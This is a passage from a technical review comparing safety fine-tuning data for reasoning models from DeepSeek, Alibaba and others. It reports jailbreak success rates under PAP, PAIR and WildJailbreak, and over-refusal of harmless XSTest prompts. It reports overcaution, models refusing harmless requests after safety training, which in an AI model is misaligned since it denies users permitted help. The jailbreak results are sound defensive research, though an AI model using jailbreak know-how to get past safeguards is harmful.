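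Removing the trace had erratic effects. Training on the No CoT data left the 7B model as unsafe as before and only partly repaired the 8B and 32B models, but gave Qwen3-14B the lowest average in the table. The 7B result is much worse than in STAR-1's trace-removal test, where the answers alone produced most of the safety gain. STAR-1's answers were specific to each request, while No CoT repeats one sentence. No CoT also provides far less text to learn from, with about 17,000 tokens in its 1,000 refusals compared with nearly 400,000 in the Improved set.

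The trained models' behavior suggests another reason. According to the group, a No CoT model leaves the trace empty when it detects a harmful request, but otherwise writes a normal trace and may comply. So it has to detect the harm before writing anything. A model trained on Short or Template traces can use the first few sentences to interpret the request.

Qwen3-14B may have done better because it already supported the format. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, and Li and colleagues used an empty trace to switch them into the non-reasoning mode. The No CoT training could therefore have simply taught Qwen3-14B to use that mode for suspicious requests. The R1-Distill models had no such mode. This explanation fits the results, but the group did not test it.

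### Qwen3-14B and the direction of the developer gap

Qwen3-14B is the only model in the study that DeepSeek did not make, so it provides a comparison between developers. The table shows attack success rates before and after training on Improved traces.

| Model | Plain requests | PAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60% → 4% | 64% → 4% | 66% → 12% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46% → 0% | 52% → 4% | 82% → 14% |
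| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36% → 0% | 56% → 2% | 64% → 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% → 0% | 84% → 2% | 92% → 18% |

Untreated Qwen3-14B was far safer than any of DeepSeek's three R1-Distill models on plain requests, but it was the least safe of the four under the PAP and PAIR jailbreaks. Whether Alibaba's safety training looks better or worse than DeepSeek's therefore depends on which kind of request is tested. Averaging the three tests hides both differences, because Qwen3-14B averages 60.0% and the R1-Distill models average between 52.0% and 63.3%.

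The low rate on plain requests also appears outside the small test. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that, as judged by Qwen3Guard, Qwen3-8B responded safely to 97.3% of plain AdvBench requests and Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B to 75.0%, both in thinking mode.

The 92% under PAIR depends much more on the details of the attack. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that untreated Qwen3-4B resisted PAIR 72% of the time, an attack success rate of 28%. Two sizes of the same model family probably don't differ that much in safety, and the smaller one is unlikely to be safer. The gap more likely comes from differences in the attacking model, the number of attempts or the judge. The Tsinghua–Huawei group allowed PAIR up to three attempts per request.

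Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, found a similar reversal between newer models from the same two developers. On ordinary safety tests, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's full-sized R1 scored 97.4 out of 100 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.6. On jailbreaks, R1 scored 51.8 and the Qwen model 99.5. Some of DeepSeek's lead on ordinary safety comes from how the test is built, because the Qwen3.5 models lost most of their points on two moderation services and scored nearly perfectly on several other tests. Still, both studies show that the ranking of developers can reverse when the kind of request changes.

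Resistance to jailbreaks can also change with the release date. Li and colleagues found that Alibaba's models from July and September 2025 were significantly safer under attack than Qwen3, so Qwen3-14B's weakness was not a lasting feature of Alibaba's models.

On plain requests, Improved traces closed 100% of the gap to Qwen3-14B for the 7B model, 110% for the 8B and 113% for the 32B. Even Default traces closed 71%, 86% and 100%, so 1,000 mediocre examples were enough to remove most of the apparent difference between the developers on this measure. However, Qwen3-14B's score of 4% represents only two unsafe responses. Qwen3-14B also has a different base model from the three students, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of what Alibaba did after pretraining.

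Under PAIR, Qwen3-14B was the model that needed improvement, so the R1-Distill models had no gap to close. Default traces barely helped Qwen3-14B, lowering its average from 60.0% to 58.0% and its rate under PAIR from 92% to 90%. This makes sense if Default traces mainly teach a model to recognize an openly harmful request. Qwen3-14B could already do that, and traces full of weak vacillation would not have taught it to recognize a disguised one. After training on Improved traces, all four models had averages between 3.3% and 6.7%, a spread of five responses out of 150.

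### Effects on reasoning and harmless requests

For each model, the group averaged accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. It also measured over-refusal on the 150 harmless XSTest prompts not used for training. The table shows these results averaged over the four models.

| Training set | Reasoning accuracy | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 2.0% |
| Default | 64.0% | 1.9% |
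| RealSafe | 65.1% | 5.5% |
| Improved | 62.7% | 7.5% |
| Short | 63.7% | 6.9% |
| Template | 64.1% | 9.4% |
| No CoT | 56.0% | 4.8% |

The group says training on RealSafe and Improved traces left reasoning largely unaffected. That is accurate for most of the models, but training on Improved traces lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score by 5.3 points and Qwen3-14B's by 3.4. The Llama result is doubtful because, before safety training, the model solved only 63.8% of MATH-500 in this study, compared with 91.3% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The prompt or scoring probably lowered that baseline score.

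The No CoT condition seriously damaged two models. The 32B model's MATH-500 score fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, while its programming score rose slightly. Qwen3-14B's programming score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its mathematics scores barely changed. These drops resemble the safety tax that Huang and colleagues described. Since each model got much worse in only one area, training may have taught them to skip their reasoning on certain kinds of problems.

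Over-refusal stayed far below that of the RealSafe-R1 models, probably largely because of the 100 harmless examples. But those examples came from XSTest, as did the test prompts, so a student could have learned XSTest's style of harmless question without getting better at judging alarming words in general.

The measurement may also make models that write long traces appear to refuse less often. The group limited XSTest responses to 256 tokens, which is shorter than the average RealSafe or Improved training example. A model that writes traces of similar length could reach the limit before it refuses. Short and Template models would usually reach their answer in time, so their refusals would be easier to detect. This could explain why the 7B model appeared to refuse 12.0% of harmless prompts after Short training and 6.7% after Improved, although the 32B model appeared to refuse more often after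 Improved.

### Comparison with the STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 models

The July 2026 version of *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* uses the four students above. An earlier version combined the 1,000 safety examples with 4,000 mathematics problems solved by R1 instead of the XSTest prompts. It also compared the group's models with those from the STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 teams. All of these models started from the same R1-Distill models and were tested in the same way.

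| Training data | Size | Attack success rate, PAIR | Attack success rate, average | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 7B | 42.0% | 18.7% | 34.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 7B | 8.0% | 3.3% | 36.0% |
| Improved | 7B | 8.0% | 4.7% | 13.6% |
| STAR-1 | 32B | 46.0% | 19.3% | 12.4% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 32B | 12.0% | 5.3% | 16.0% |
| Improved | 32B | 6.0% | 5.3% | 15.2% |

Training on 1,000 safety examples with Improved traces protected models as well as training on RealSafe-R1's 15,000. At 7B, the Improved set caused less than half as much over-refusal, but at 32B this advantage almost disappeared. All three datasets worked almost perfectly on plain requests, and STAR-1 did worse only on jailbreak attacks. Every harmful request in the Improved set was wrapped in a jailbreak template, while STAR-1 drew its requests from a broad mix of sources. Training on disguised requests could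 therefore explain as much of the difference between these two sets as the traces do.

The over-refusal figure for the 7B STAR-1 model agrees with In and colleagues' measurement. The 36.0% for the 7B RealSafe model is far below the 88.8% that Zhang and colleagues reported, and the 256-token limit may account for some of the difference.

### How many examples, how much training and which harmless data

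The earlier version also includes ablations, which change one part of the training setup at a time. Reducing the number of safety examples from 1,000 to 400 made little difference to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its average attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 6.0% with Improved and Template traces, and from 4.7% to 5.3% with Short ones, a difference of one or two responses out of 150. Safety seems to level off after relatively few examples, much as it did when Wang and colleagues compared 1,000 SafeChain examples with 40,000.

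One result in this ablation looks suspicious. The model solved 80.0% of MATH-500 when trained with 400 Improved examples, but 90.6% with 1,000. Less safety data should not hurt math performance more when the number of math examples stays the same. If two training runs can differ by ten points for reasons unrelated to the safety data, many of the study's smaller changes in reasoning scores are weak evidence of the data's effect.

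The group also varied the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the number of passes over the data from one to five. Short and Template traces worked with low learning rates and few passes, while Improved traces needed more training. The student was also easier to overtrain on the brief formats, and it then began refusing many harmless requests, perhaps because it had memorized a simple pattern that always ended in refusal. A comparison that uses one learning rate for every format can therefore favor one of them by accident.

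Leaving out the 4,000 mathematics examples made it harder to reduce harmful responses without increasing over-refusal, especially with Short and Template traces. The student remained unsafe at the lowest settings and quickly began to refuse too much at higher ones. This balance was easier to strike with Improved traces. Mathematics problems give the student regular practice at answering, but they can't teach it to tell harmless requests from harmful ones because they contain no alarming words.

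Removing the mathematics data did not noticeably harm reasoning. The choice of student model mattered more. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B kept its reasoning ability under nearly all settings, while s1.1-3B, from the same series as the main model in *Safety Tax*, consistently lost some. The group points out that the s1.1 models had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, far fewer than DeepSeek used for its students. Reasoning ability learned from so few examples may be easier to disrupt. If so, *Safety Tax* tested models that lose it unusually easily.

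The ablations covered only the 3B and 7B models because of limited computing resources. The study did not test whether 400 examples would also be enough for a 32B model, or whether the same learning rates would suit it.

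## The same safety data in models from different developers

Nearly all the models in the experiments so far came from DeepSeek. Those experiments show how much safety data can improve a less safe model, but a comparison between developers also depends on how the same data affect a safer one. If a dataset improved Alibaba's models as much as DeepSeek's, training both on it would not change the safety gap between them.

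In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), of Michigan State University and IBM, compared models from different developers after training on the same safety data. They fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (with thinking mode on) on STAR-1, on SafeChain and on R2D-R1. They also fine-tuned Granite 4.0 Tiny, a small IBM model, on STAR-1.

### Three datasets in two models

R2D-R1 comes from *Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a project at Beihang University and the Chinese company Baidu. R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote reasoning traces for ordinary instructions and for harmful requests from AdvBench. Each step ends with a label marking it as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. The 70B model first labeled its own steps but mostly chose "rethink", so the group had a guard model relabel them.

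Zhu and colleagues also designed an extra training objective, contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), to make the student better at choosing these labels:

loss = −log σ(log p(correct label) − log p(opposite label))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct label becomes more probable relative to the opposite one.

Jia and colleagues measured safety with two tests, AttaQ and AIR-Bench, on which higher scores mean safer responses. AttaQ has adversarial questions in seven categories of harm. A reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, grades each response, and the group rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.37 is an average grade, not the share of responses that were safe. AIR-Bench covers 314 narrowly defined risks, and its score is the share of requests that the model refuses, as judged by GPT-4o.

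| Training data | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Suppose first that only DeepSeek's model gets the safety data. The gap on AttaQ is 0.73 − 0.37 = 0.36. STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's score by 0.39, so it closed 0.39 ÷ 0.36 = 108% of the gap. R2D-R1 closed 53% and SafeChain 0%. On AIR-Bench, where the gap is only 0.14, STAR-1 closed 236% and R2D-R1 107%, while SafeChain widened the gap by 7%.

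The 236% is less impressive than it looks because Qwen3-8B refused only 40% of AIR-Bench's requests, a score that was easy to exceed. The gap is also so small that rounding matters. With scores published to two decimals, the true share could be anywhere from 220% to 254%.

Even the 108% depends on which model is used as the reference. Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning traces, scored about 0.90 in each of the three AttaQ categories for which Jia and colleagues quote figures. Measured against that score, STAR-1 closed about 74% of the gap. Qwen3-8B was safer with its thinking mode off, scoring 0.90 on questions about deception compared with 0.71 with thinking on. So STAR-1 could close the gap to Qwen3 partly because Qwen3 also gets less safe when it reasons.

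Too little training does not explain why SafeChain failed to improve the DeepSeek model. The group made five passes over STAR-1 but only one over SafeChain and the other larger dataset, because longer training damaged reasoning. At 256 examples per update, that is still about 156 updates for SafeChain and 20 for STAR-1.

Training on R2D-R1 harmed reasoning the most. It lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 score from 74.2% to 60.1% and the DeepSeek model's from 46.3% to 39.6%. Training on STAR-1 changed both scores by less than a point. The study didn't test whether the models refuse harmless requests, which is a serious omission because STAR-1 models refuse many of them in other studies. AIR-Bench gives higher scores for refusals, so over-refusal could explain some of the DeepSeek model's lead after STAR-1 training.

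### Training both models

The table shows Qwen3-8B's lead over DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B when both are trained on the same safety dataset. A negative number means the DeepSeek model is ahead.

| Training data for both models | Qwen3-8B's lead, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B's lead, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| STAR-1 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| R2D-R1 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| SafeChain | 0.12 | 0.04 |

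STAR-1 added only 0.05 to Qwen3-8B's AttaQ score, so Alibaba could not have restored its lead by using the same data. On this test, STAR-1 seems to provide almost entirely the same safety improvements that Alibaba had already made to Qwen3.

SafeChain also narrowed the gap, by two thirds on AttaQ, but only because Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.73 to 0.49. A smaller gap between developers' models is a sign of success only if the weaker model has improved.

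*STAR-S*, from the Harbin Institute of Technology, makes a similar comparison with two larger models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-14B, both fine-tuned with LoRA. It uses a different judge, MD-Judge. Its plain requests come from AdvBench and HEx-PHI, and its jailbreak score averages six kinds of attack, several of which hide the request in computer code or fiction. The first four columns of results give safety rates, and the last two give the share of harmless prompts refused.

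| Training data | Plain, R1-Distill | Plain, Qwen3 | Jailbreaks, R1-Distill | Jailbreaks, Qwen3 | Harmless refused, R1-Distill | Harmless refused, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 93.6% | 21.9% | 20.8% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
| SafeChain | 79.3% | 76.6% | 55.2% | 33.4% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| STAR-1 | 98.6% | 99.6% | 56.6% | 62.5% | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| RealSafe-R1's instruction | 99.7% | 100.0% | 84.2% | 86.2% | 21.7% | 23.3% |

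The two jailbreak scores for SafeChain are averages of the six individual results. The paper prints 58.1% and 23.7% instead, which don't match those results, so the exact values are uncertain.

On plain requests, the untreated models were 33.3 points apart. STAR-1 closed 115% of that gap and SafeChain closed 57%. Under jailbreak attacks there was almost no gap, similar to what the Tsinghua–Huawei group found for the same Qwen model.

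Over-refusal rates also converged. Before training on STAR-1, DeepSeek's model refused twice as many harmless prompts as Qwen3-14B, and afterward the two were within a point of each other. Training tripled Qwen3-14B's resistance to jailbreaks, but its safety on plain requests rose by 6 points while its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by 10.

### Why SafeChain makes Qwen3 less safe

In both studies, SafeChain made a Qwen3 model much less safe on the main test of harmful requests. *ThinkSafe*, by researchers at KAIST, KRAFTON and UC Berkeley, shows that this happened at more than one model size. The researchers trained nine models with LoRA and tested them on StrongREJECT, with Llama Guard as the judge. These are the rates of harmful responses, so lower is better.

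| Model | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Self-generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.5% | 72.8% | 38.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% | 57.5% | 7.7% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% | 41.2% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 39.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.2% | 46.7% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 46.7% | not tested | 0.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.1% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 74.1% |
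| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.6% | 54.6% | 47.9% | 41.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.0% | 46.3% | 3.5% | 26.5% |

Training on SafeChain made all three DeepSeek models somewhat safer and all six Qwen3 models less safe. The unsafe response rates of the four largest Qwen3 models rose from between 3% and 8% to between 39% and 47%. SafeChain's teacher, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, gave unsafe responses to 44.7% of StrongREJECT requests when Jiang and colleagues tested it. The similar rates suggest that these Qwen3 models became less safe by imitating a less safe teacher, although the two studies may have used different versions of the judge.

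SafeChain's filter may explain how 40,000 responses labeled safe could have this effect. It kept mostly requests that were easy for its teacher. A student that learns the teacher's way of reasoning through those requests could apply it to harder ones, where the teacher often complies.

A further experiment in *ThinkSafe* supports this explanation. *ThinkSafe* repeated SafeChain's procedure, including the filter, but had Qwen3-8B write its own responses to the same prompts. The safety average combines harmful-response rates on three tests with the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts, so lower is better. It rose from 19.6% to 21.3% with Qwen3-8B's own responses, but to 29.4% with the original SafeChain responses. The prompts and filter can therefore explain only a small part of the damage, and most of it seems to come from which model wrote the responses.

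The harm was largely confined to plain requests. On WildJailbreak, SafeChain slightly reduced harmful responses in the four Qwen3 models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Qwen3 already performed poorly on that benchmark, so its safety had less room to decline.

STAR-1's results also vary, even between DeepSeek's own models. With Qwen3-8B as the reference, STAR-1 closed 102% of the StrongREJECT gap for R1-Distill-Llama-8B but only 26% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Wang and colleagues had made the 7B model very safe with the same thousand examples, but they updated all of its parameters, while *ThinkSafe* used LoRA, which may be too weak for some students. The share of the gap closed can depend on the training method as much as on the data.

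### Do R1's traces suit DeepSeek's models better?

On IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.02, compared with 0.39 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Granite has an unusual architecture that combines a standard transformer with Mamba layers, which process text in sequence with a fixed-size memory. Jia and colleagues suggest that R1-written data suit models distilled from R1 because the traces resemble those models' earlier training data in style and format, and that Granite's different pretraining makes it harder for the model to learn from the data.

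To test this, they measured how predictable STAR-1's text was to each model. For each example, they averaged the negative log-likelihood of the 60% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. This average is higher when the text is less predictable. STAR-1 was consistently more predictable to the DeepSeek model than to Granite, which they say confirms their explanation.

It does confirm that such text is more familiar to the DeepSeek model, but it doesn't show that familiarity caused the larger gain. The comparison includes only two models, and they differ in almost everything else, including how they split text into tokens, which affects any per-token average. A model may even learn less from familiar text, as SafeChain's small effect on another R1-Distill model in *Safety Tax* suggested.

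A simpler explanation is that Granite started from a much higher score than the DeepSeek model, which began at 0.37. Granite still scored below the DeepSeek model's 0.76 after training, so it must have begun below about 0.74. Qwen3-8B is a fairer comparison because it began at 0.73 and, like Granite, is not descended from R1. It gained 0.05, which reduces the unexplained difference in gains from 0.37 to 0.03. All three models finished fairly close together. If SFT pulls each student toward the behavior in the data, a student already near that behavior has little to gain.

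Granite started with a high score but still had room to improve. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher, at about 0.90, and reinforcement learning on the same requests raised Granite's score by more than 0.05. Poor fit could still explain part of the small gain.

Other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek's data work best in DeepSeek's models. R1-Distill-Llama-70B generated both R2D-R1 and SafeChain, yet R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 0.19 from one and nothing from the other. Zhu and colleagues had also created R2D-R1 for models unrelated to R1. Their full method, which includes CPO, cut the PAIR attack's success rate from 52% to 1% for Meta's Llama-3-8B, from 62% to 0% for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, and from 40% to 11% for a 7B model from the French company Mistral. The data clearly transferred across developers, although the test was fairly easy. The group reused attacks that were not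 adapted to the trained models, and some test requests came from AdvBench, which also supplied the training requests.

The most direct evidence comes from *STAR-S*, which varied both the teacher and the student. Three models from different Chinese developers wrote responses to the same requests, with the same safety rules in their prompts. *STAR-S* then trained both 14B students on each set of responses. The results below are average safety rates under the six jailbreak attacks.

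| Teacher | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | 88.7% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (Moonshot) | 87.4% | 89.2% |

With the same teacher, the two students were never more than 1.8 points apart. DeepSeek's model was the best teacher for both, with almost the same lead over GLM-4.5 in each case, so the student DeepSeek had made got no special benefit from DeepSeek's data. But both students started from Qwen base models, so this test can't show what would happen with a model as different as Granite.

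Stronger teachers also don't reliably produce safer students. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) combined seven teachers with six small and medium-sized students from Alibaba, Meta and Google, using the larger set of requests from which STAR-1 was selected. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training requests, but their students were not consistently safer, even when teacher and student had the same base model. Small teachers reduced their students' general ability more. After training on traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost about half its score on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

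The same study suggests that the student's remaining failures come partly from its behavior before training. When a trained student gave an unsafe response, its internal state at the end of the response was closer to the original model's than when it responded safely. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore selected, from eight responses, the one least similar to the original model. This reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three test sets, but it also somewhat reduced general ability. Two students trained on identical traces can therefore fail in different ways, because each may revert to its own earlier behavior.

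Some safety data make one developer's model safer and another's less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training on a set of refusals increased jailbreak success in Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. After the researchers removed refusals they classed as "boundary" cases, training lowered jailbreak success by 6.7 points for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen3, but still raised it by 7.0 for Gemma. Gemma is much smaller than the other two models, so its size could matter as much as its developer.

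### Letting the student write its own data

If a mismatch between teacher and student causes harm, the student could write the training data itself, but an unsafe student writes unsafe responses. *ThinkSafe* therefore adds an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes its trace and refusal, and Llama Guard removes anything unsafe. For harmless requests, the model responds as usual. *ThinkSafe* then trains the same model on these responses with the instruction deleted, so that it learns to refuse without being told to.

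The safety data worked very well for Qwen3. Qwen3-4B's harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and its average reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. DeepSeek's models improved less and remained far less safe than Qwen3. The effect on the gap between developers is clearest when both models get the same treatment, as in this table of safety averages, where lower is better.

| Training data | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B | Difference in points |
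|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 19.6% | 19.5 |
| STAR-1 | 13.6% | 15.4% | −1.9 |
| SafeChain | 33.7% | 29.4% | 4.3 |
| Self-generated | 19.1% | 4.5% | 14.6 |

STAR-1 made the two models about equally safe. Training on self-generated data closed only a quarter of the gap between them, and the gap between R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B grew slightly, from 24.2 points to 25.0. This makes sense if data from a shared teacher makes different models behave more alike, while a model trained on its own outputs can only draw on what its developer already trained into it.

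The theoretical argument for self-generated data rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Let p be the student's original distribution over responses to a request, and a the share of those responses that a safety filter accepts. Let p⁺ be the student's distribution over the accepted responses alone. For any set of training responses r that all pass the filter,

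KL(r‖p) = −log a + KL(r‖p⁺)

The first term is the unavoidable penalty for giving up unsafe responses. The second is an extra penalty, which is zero only if the training responses have the same distribution as the student's own accepted responses.

In a made-up example, a student model gives a short refusal 30% of the time, a refusal with a long explanation 10% of the time, and complies the other 60%. The filter accepts both kinds of refusal, so a = 0.4, and any dataset that passes it has a KL divergence from the student of at least −log 0.4 = 0.92. The student's own refusals, three quarters of them short, meet this minimum. If a teacher writes the refusals instead and makes 90% of them long, the divergence rises by 0.95, to about twice the minimum. Training on either dataset would teach the student to refuse, but the teacher's would also teach it to write longer refusals.

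The instruction to refuse complicates this, because it may change which refusals the student writes. *ThinkSafe* therefore proves only a conditional result. Self-generated data stay closer to the student on average when

(1 − λ) × G_harmless + λ × G_harmful > λ × H

Here λ is the share of harmful requests, the two G terms are the teacher's extra cost on each kind of request, and H is the extra cost the instruction introduces. The condition does not include the teacher's size, so even a teacher the same size as the student can be a poor match.

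The proof is about how much the training data differ from the student model's usual output. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show that a smaller difference makes a model safer or better at reasoning. The paper measures the difference with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. For Qwen3-1.7B, the self-generated data had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1 had 7.35. Yet the model trained on STAR-1 gave slightly fewer harmful responses on StrongREJECT and had a slightly higher reasoning average than the model trained on self-generated data. It also refused more harmless requests (10.8% compared with 2.0%) and resisted WildJailbreak less well.

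*ThinkSafe*'s exchange of teachers is better evidence that fit affects reasoning.

*ThinkSafe* had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B each write safety data, again with the instruction to refuse, and trained each model on the other's data. Both lost reasoning ability. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points, which would put it at about 42%, well below the 54% its teacher, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had scored. Imitating a weaker reasoner therefore can't fully explain the loss.

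For safety, the exchange favored the DeepSeek model. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's safety average improved by 14.3 points with Qwen3's data, compared with 8.0 with its own. In a repeat with larger models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved by 25.3 with data from Qwen3-8B, compared with 14.3 with its own. If the 25.3 is also in percentage points, it closed about 105% of the gap to untreated Qwen3-8B, making the DeepSeek model about as safe as Qwen's, though it lost some reasoning ability.

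Rewriting a teacher's data may avoid some of that loss in reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* has the student restate each trace and answer in its own words before training. The study covers only s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B, so it provides no comparison between developers. When the 7B model was trained on rewritten STAR-1 data instead of the original, its safety rate was almost the same (98.1% versus 98.4%) and its reasoning average was higher (44.1% versus 40.7%), though still far below the 57.8% it had before safety training.

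Rewriting helped much more with DirectRefusal, the *Safety Tax* dataset in which every trace is the same single sentence. The reasoning average rose from 18.5% to 48.7%. But rewriting also replaced that one sentence with a thousand different ones, so the added variety could explain much of the improvement.

How well the data fits the model may matter more for safety when training is light. With QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory, the original DirectRefusal data left the 7B model's safety rate at 38.3%, while the rewritten data raised it to 98.7%. All three safety scores behind the 38.3% are identical to the model's scores before this training, so the original data apparently changed the model very little.

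Self-generated data can also bring two developers' models to about the same level when the training is more demanding. In the main method of *STAR-S*, the model is given written safety rules and the beginning of a flawed trace, usually from one of its own unsafe responses, and is asked to correct the reasoning. If it still fails to refuse, it gets a hint that the request is harmful. *STAR-S* fine-tunes the original model on the successful corrections, then uses the improved model to write better data for another round. After two rounds, the jailbreak safety rate rose from 21.9% to 93.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 20.8% to 95.8% for Qwen3-14B. However, the two models started at about the same level on these attacks, so there was no gap between them for self-generated data to preserve.

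### Reinforcement learning on the same requests

Jia and colleagues intended their SFT results mainly as a baseline for reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning, they gave both models STAR-1's requests without R1's responses and used a reward model to score the models' own responses.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
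| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

RL produced safer models than SFT in all four comparisons, but for the DeepSeek model SFT had already achieved 95% of RL's gain on AttaQ and 83% on AIR-Bench. For Qwen3-8B, which started out safer, SFT achieved only about 60% of RL's gain on each test. The AttaQ results may slightly favor RL, because a reward model grades that test and RL trains a model to score well on a different reward model, which may score responses similarly.

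The group concludes that SFT gives inconsistent safety gains and weakens reasoning. Its results with SafeChain and R2D-R1 support that, but those with STAR-1 mostly don't. The group also found that SFT made the DeepSeek model less uncertain about what to write after words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in mathematics problems, which it links to worse reasoning. But the same model's AIME 2024 score rose slightly, from 46.3% to 46.9%.

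RL does not always improve safety more than SFT. *ThinkSafe* compared SFT on self-generated data with GRPO, the RL method DeepSeek used for R1, on Qwen3-0.6B. SFT reduced the safety average, where lower is safer, from 48.2% to 29.7%, while GRPO reduced it to 37.0%. GRPO had a slightly better reasoning average (45.7% compared with 44.0%) but took 21.3 hours, about seven times as long as generating the data and running SFT.

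## Whether the data teach safety or reactivate it

STAR-1's thousand examples contain about 359,000 tokens, which seems very little for learning what counts as harmful across violence, privacy, crime and everything else a user might ask about. One explanation is that the data do teach this because models generalize well from a few clear cases. The other is that the student model had already learned it in pretraining or earlier instruction training, and the data only get the model to use that knowledge again.

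Whether the safety data teach safety or reactivate it affects how much credit they deserve. If they reactivate existing knowledge, they are a small last step that relies on the earlier model's training, and the same thousand examples might do much less for a model without that training.

### Refusals without any training

The simplest evidence for reactivation is that R1-Distill models can become much safer without any new data. Jiang and colleagues tested this by controlling the reasoning trace. In ZeroThink, they put an empty trace at the start of each response, so the model had to answer immediately. In LessThink, the trace was one fixed sentence that ended by saying the model could answer "without thinking much". In MoreThink, they kept the model reasoning until it had tried to stop ten times or written 10,000 tokens.

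The table gives safety rates, with StrongREJECT first and WildJailbreak second.

| Model | Normal trace | Empty trace | One fixed sentence | Extended trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2%, 48.8% | 95.2%, 92.8% | 71.2%, 68.4% | 31.0%, 61.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4%, 49.6% | 99.7%, 89.2% | 94.2%, 64.0% | 42.2%, 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6%, 48.8% | 99.7%, 96.8% | 98.1%, 70.8% | 61.3%, 52.0% |
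| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8%, 54.8% | 99.7%, 97.6% | 99.4%, 81.2% | 73.2%, 57.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5%, 57.2% | 99.7%, 98.8% | 99.7%, 92.4% | 76.4%, 58.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3%, 67.2% | 99.7%, 98.8% | 99.7%, 94.8% | 86.9%, 73.6% |

For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the empty trace closed 106% of the StrongREJECT gap to Alibaba's QwQ. This shows that the model could already produce safe responses to these requests. It is not a practical fix, because a model that never reasons loses the ability that makes it useful.

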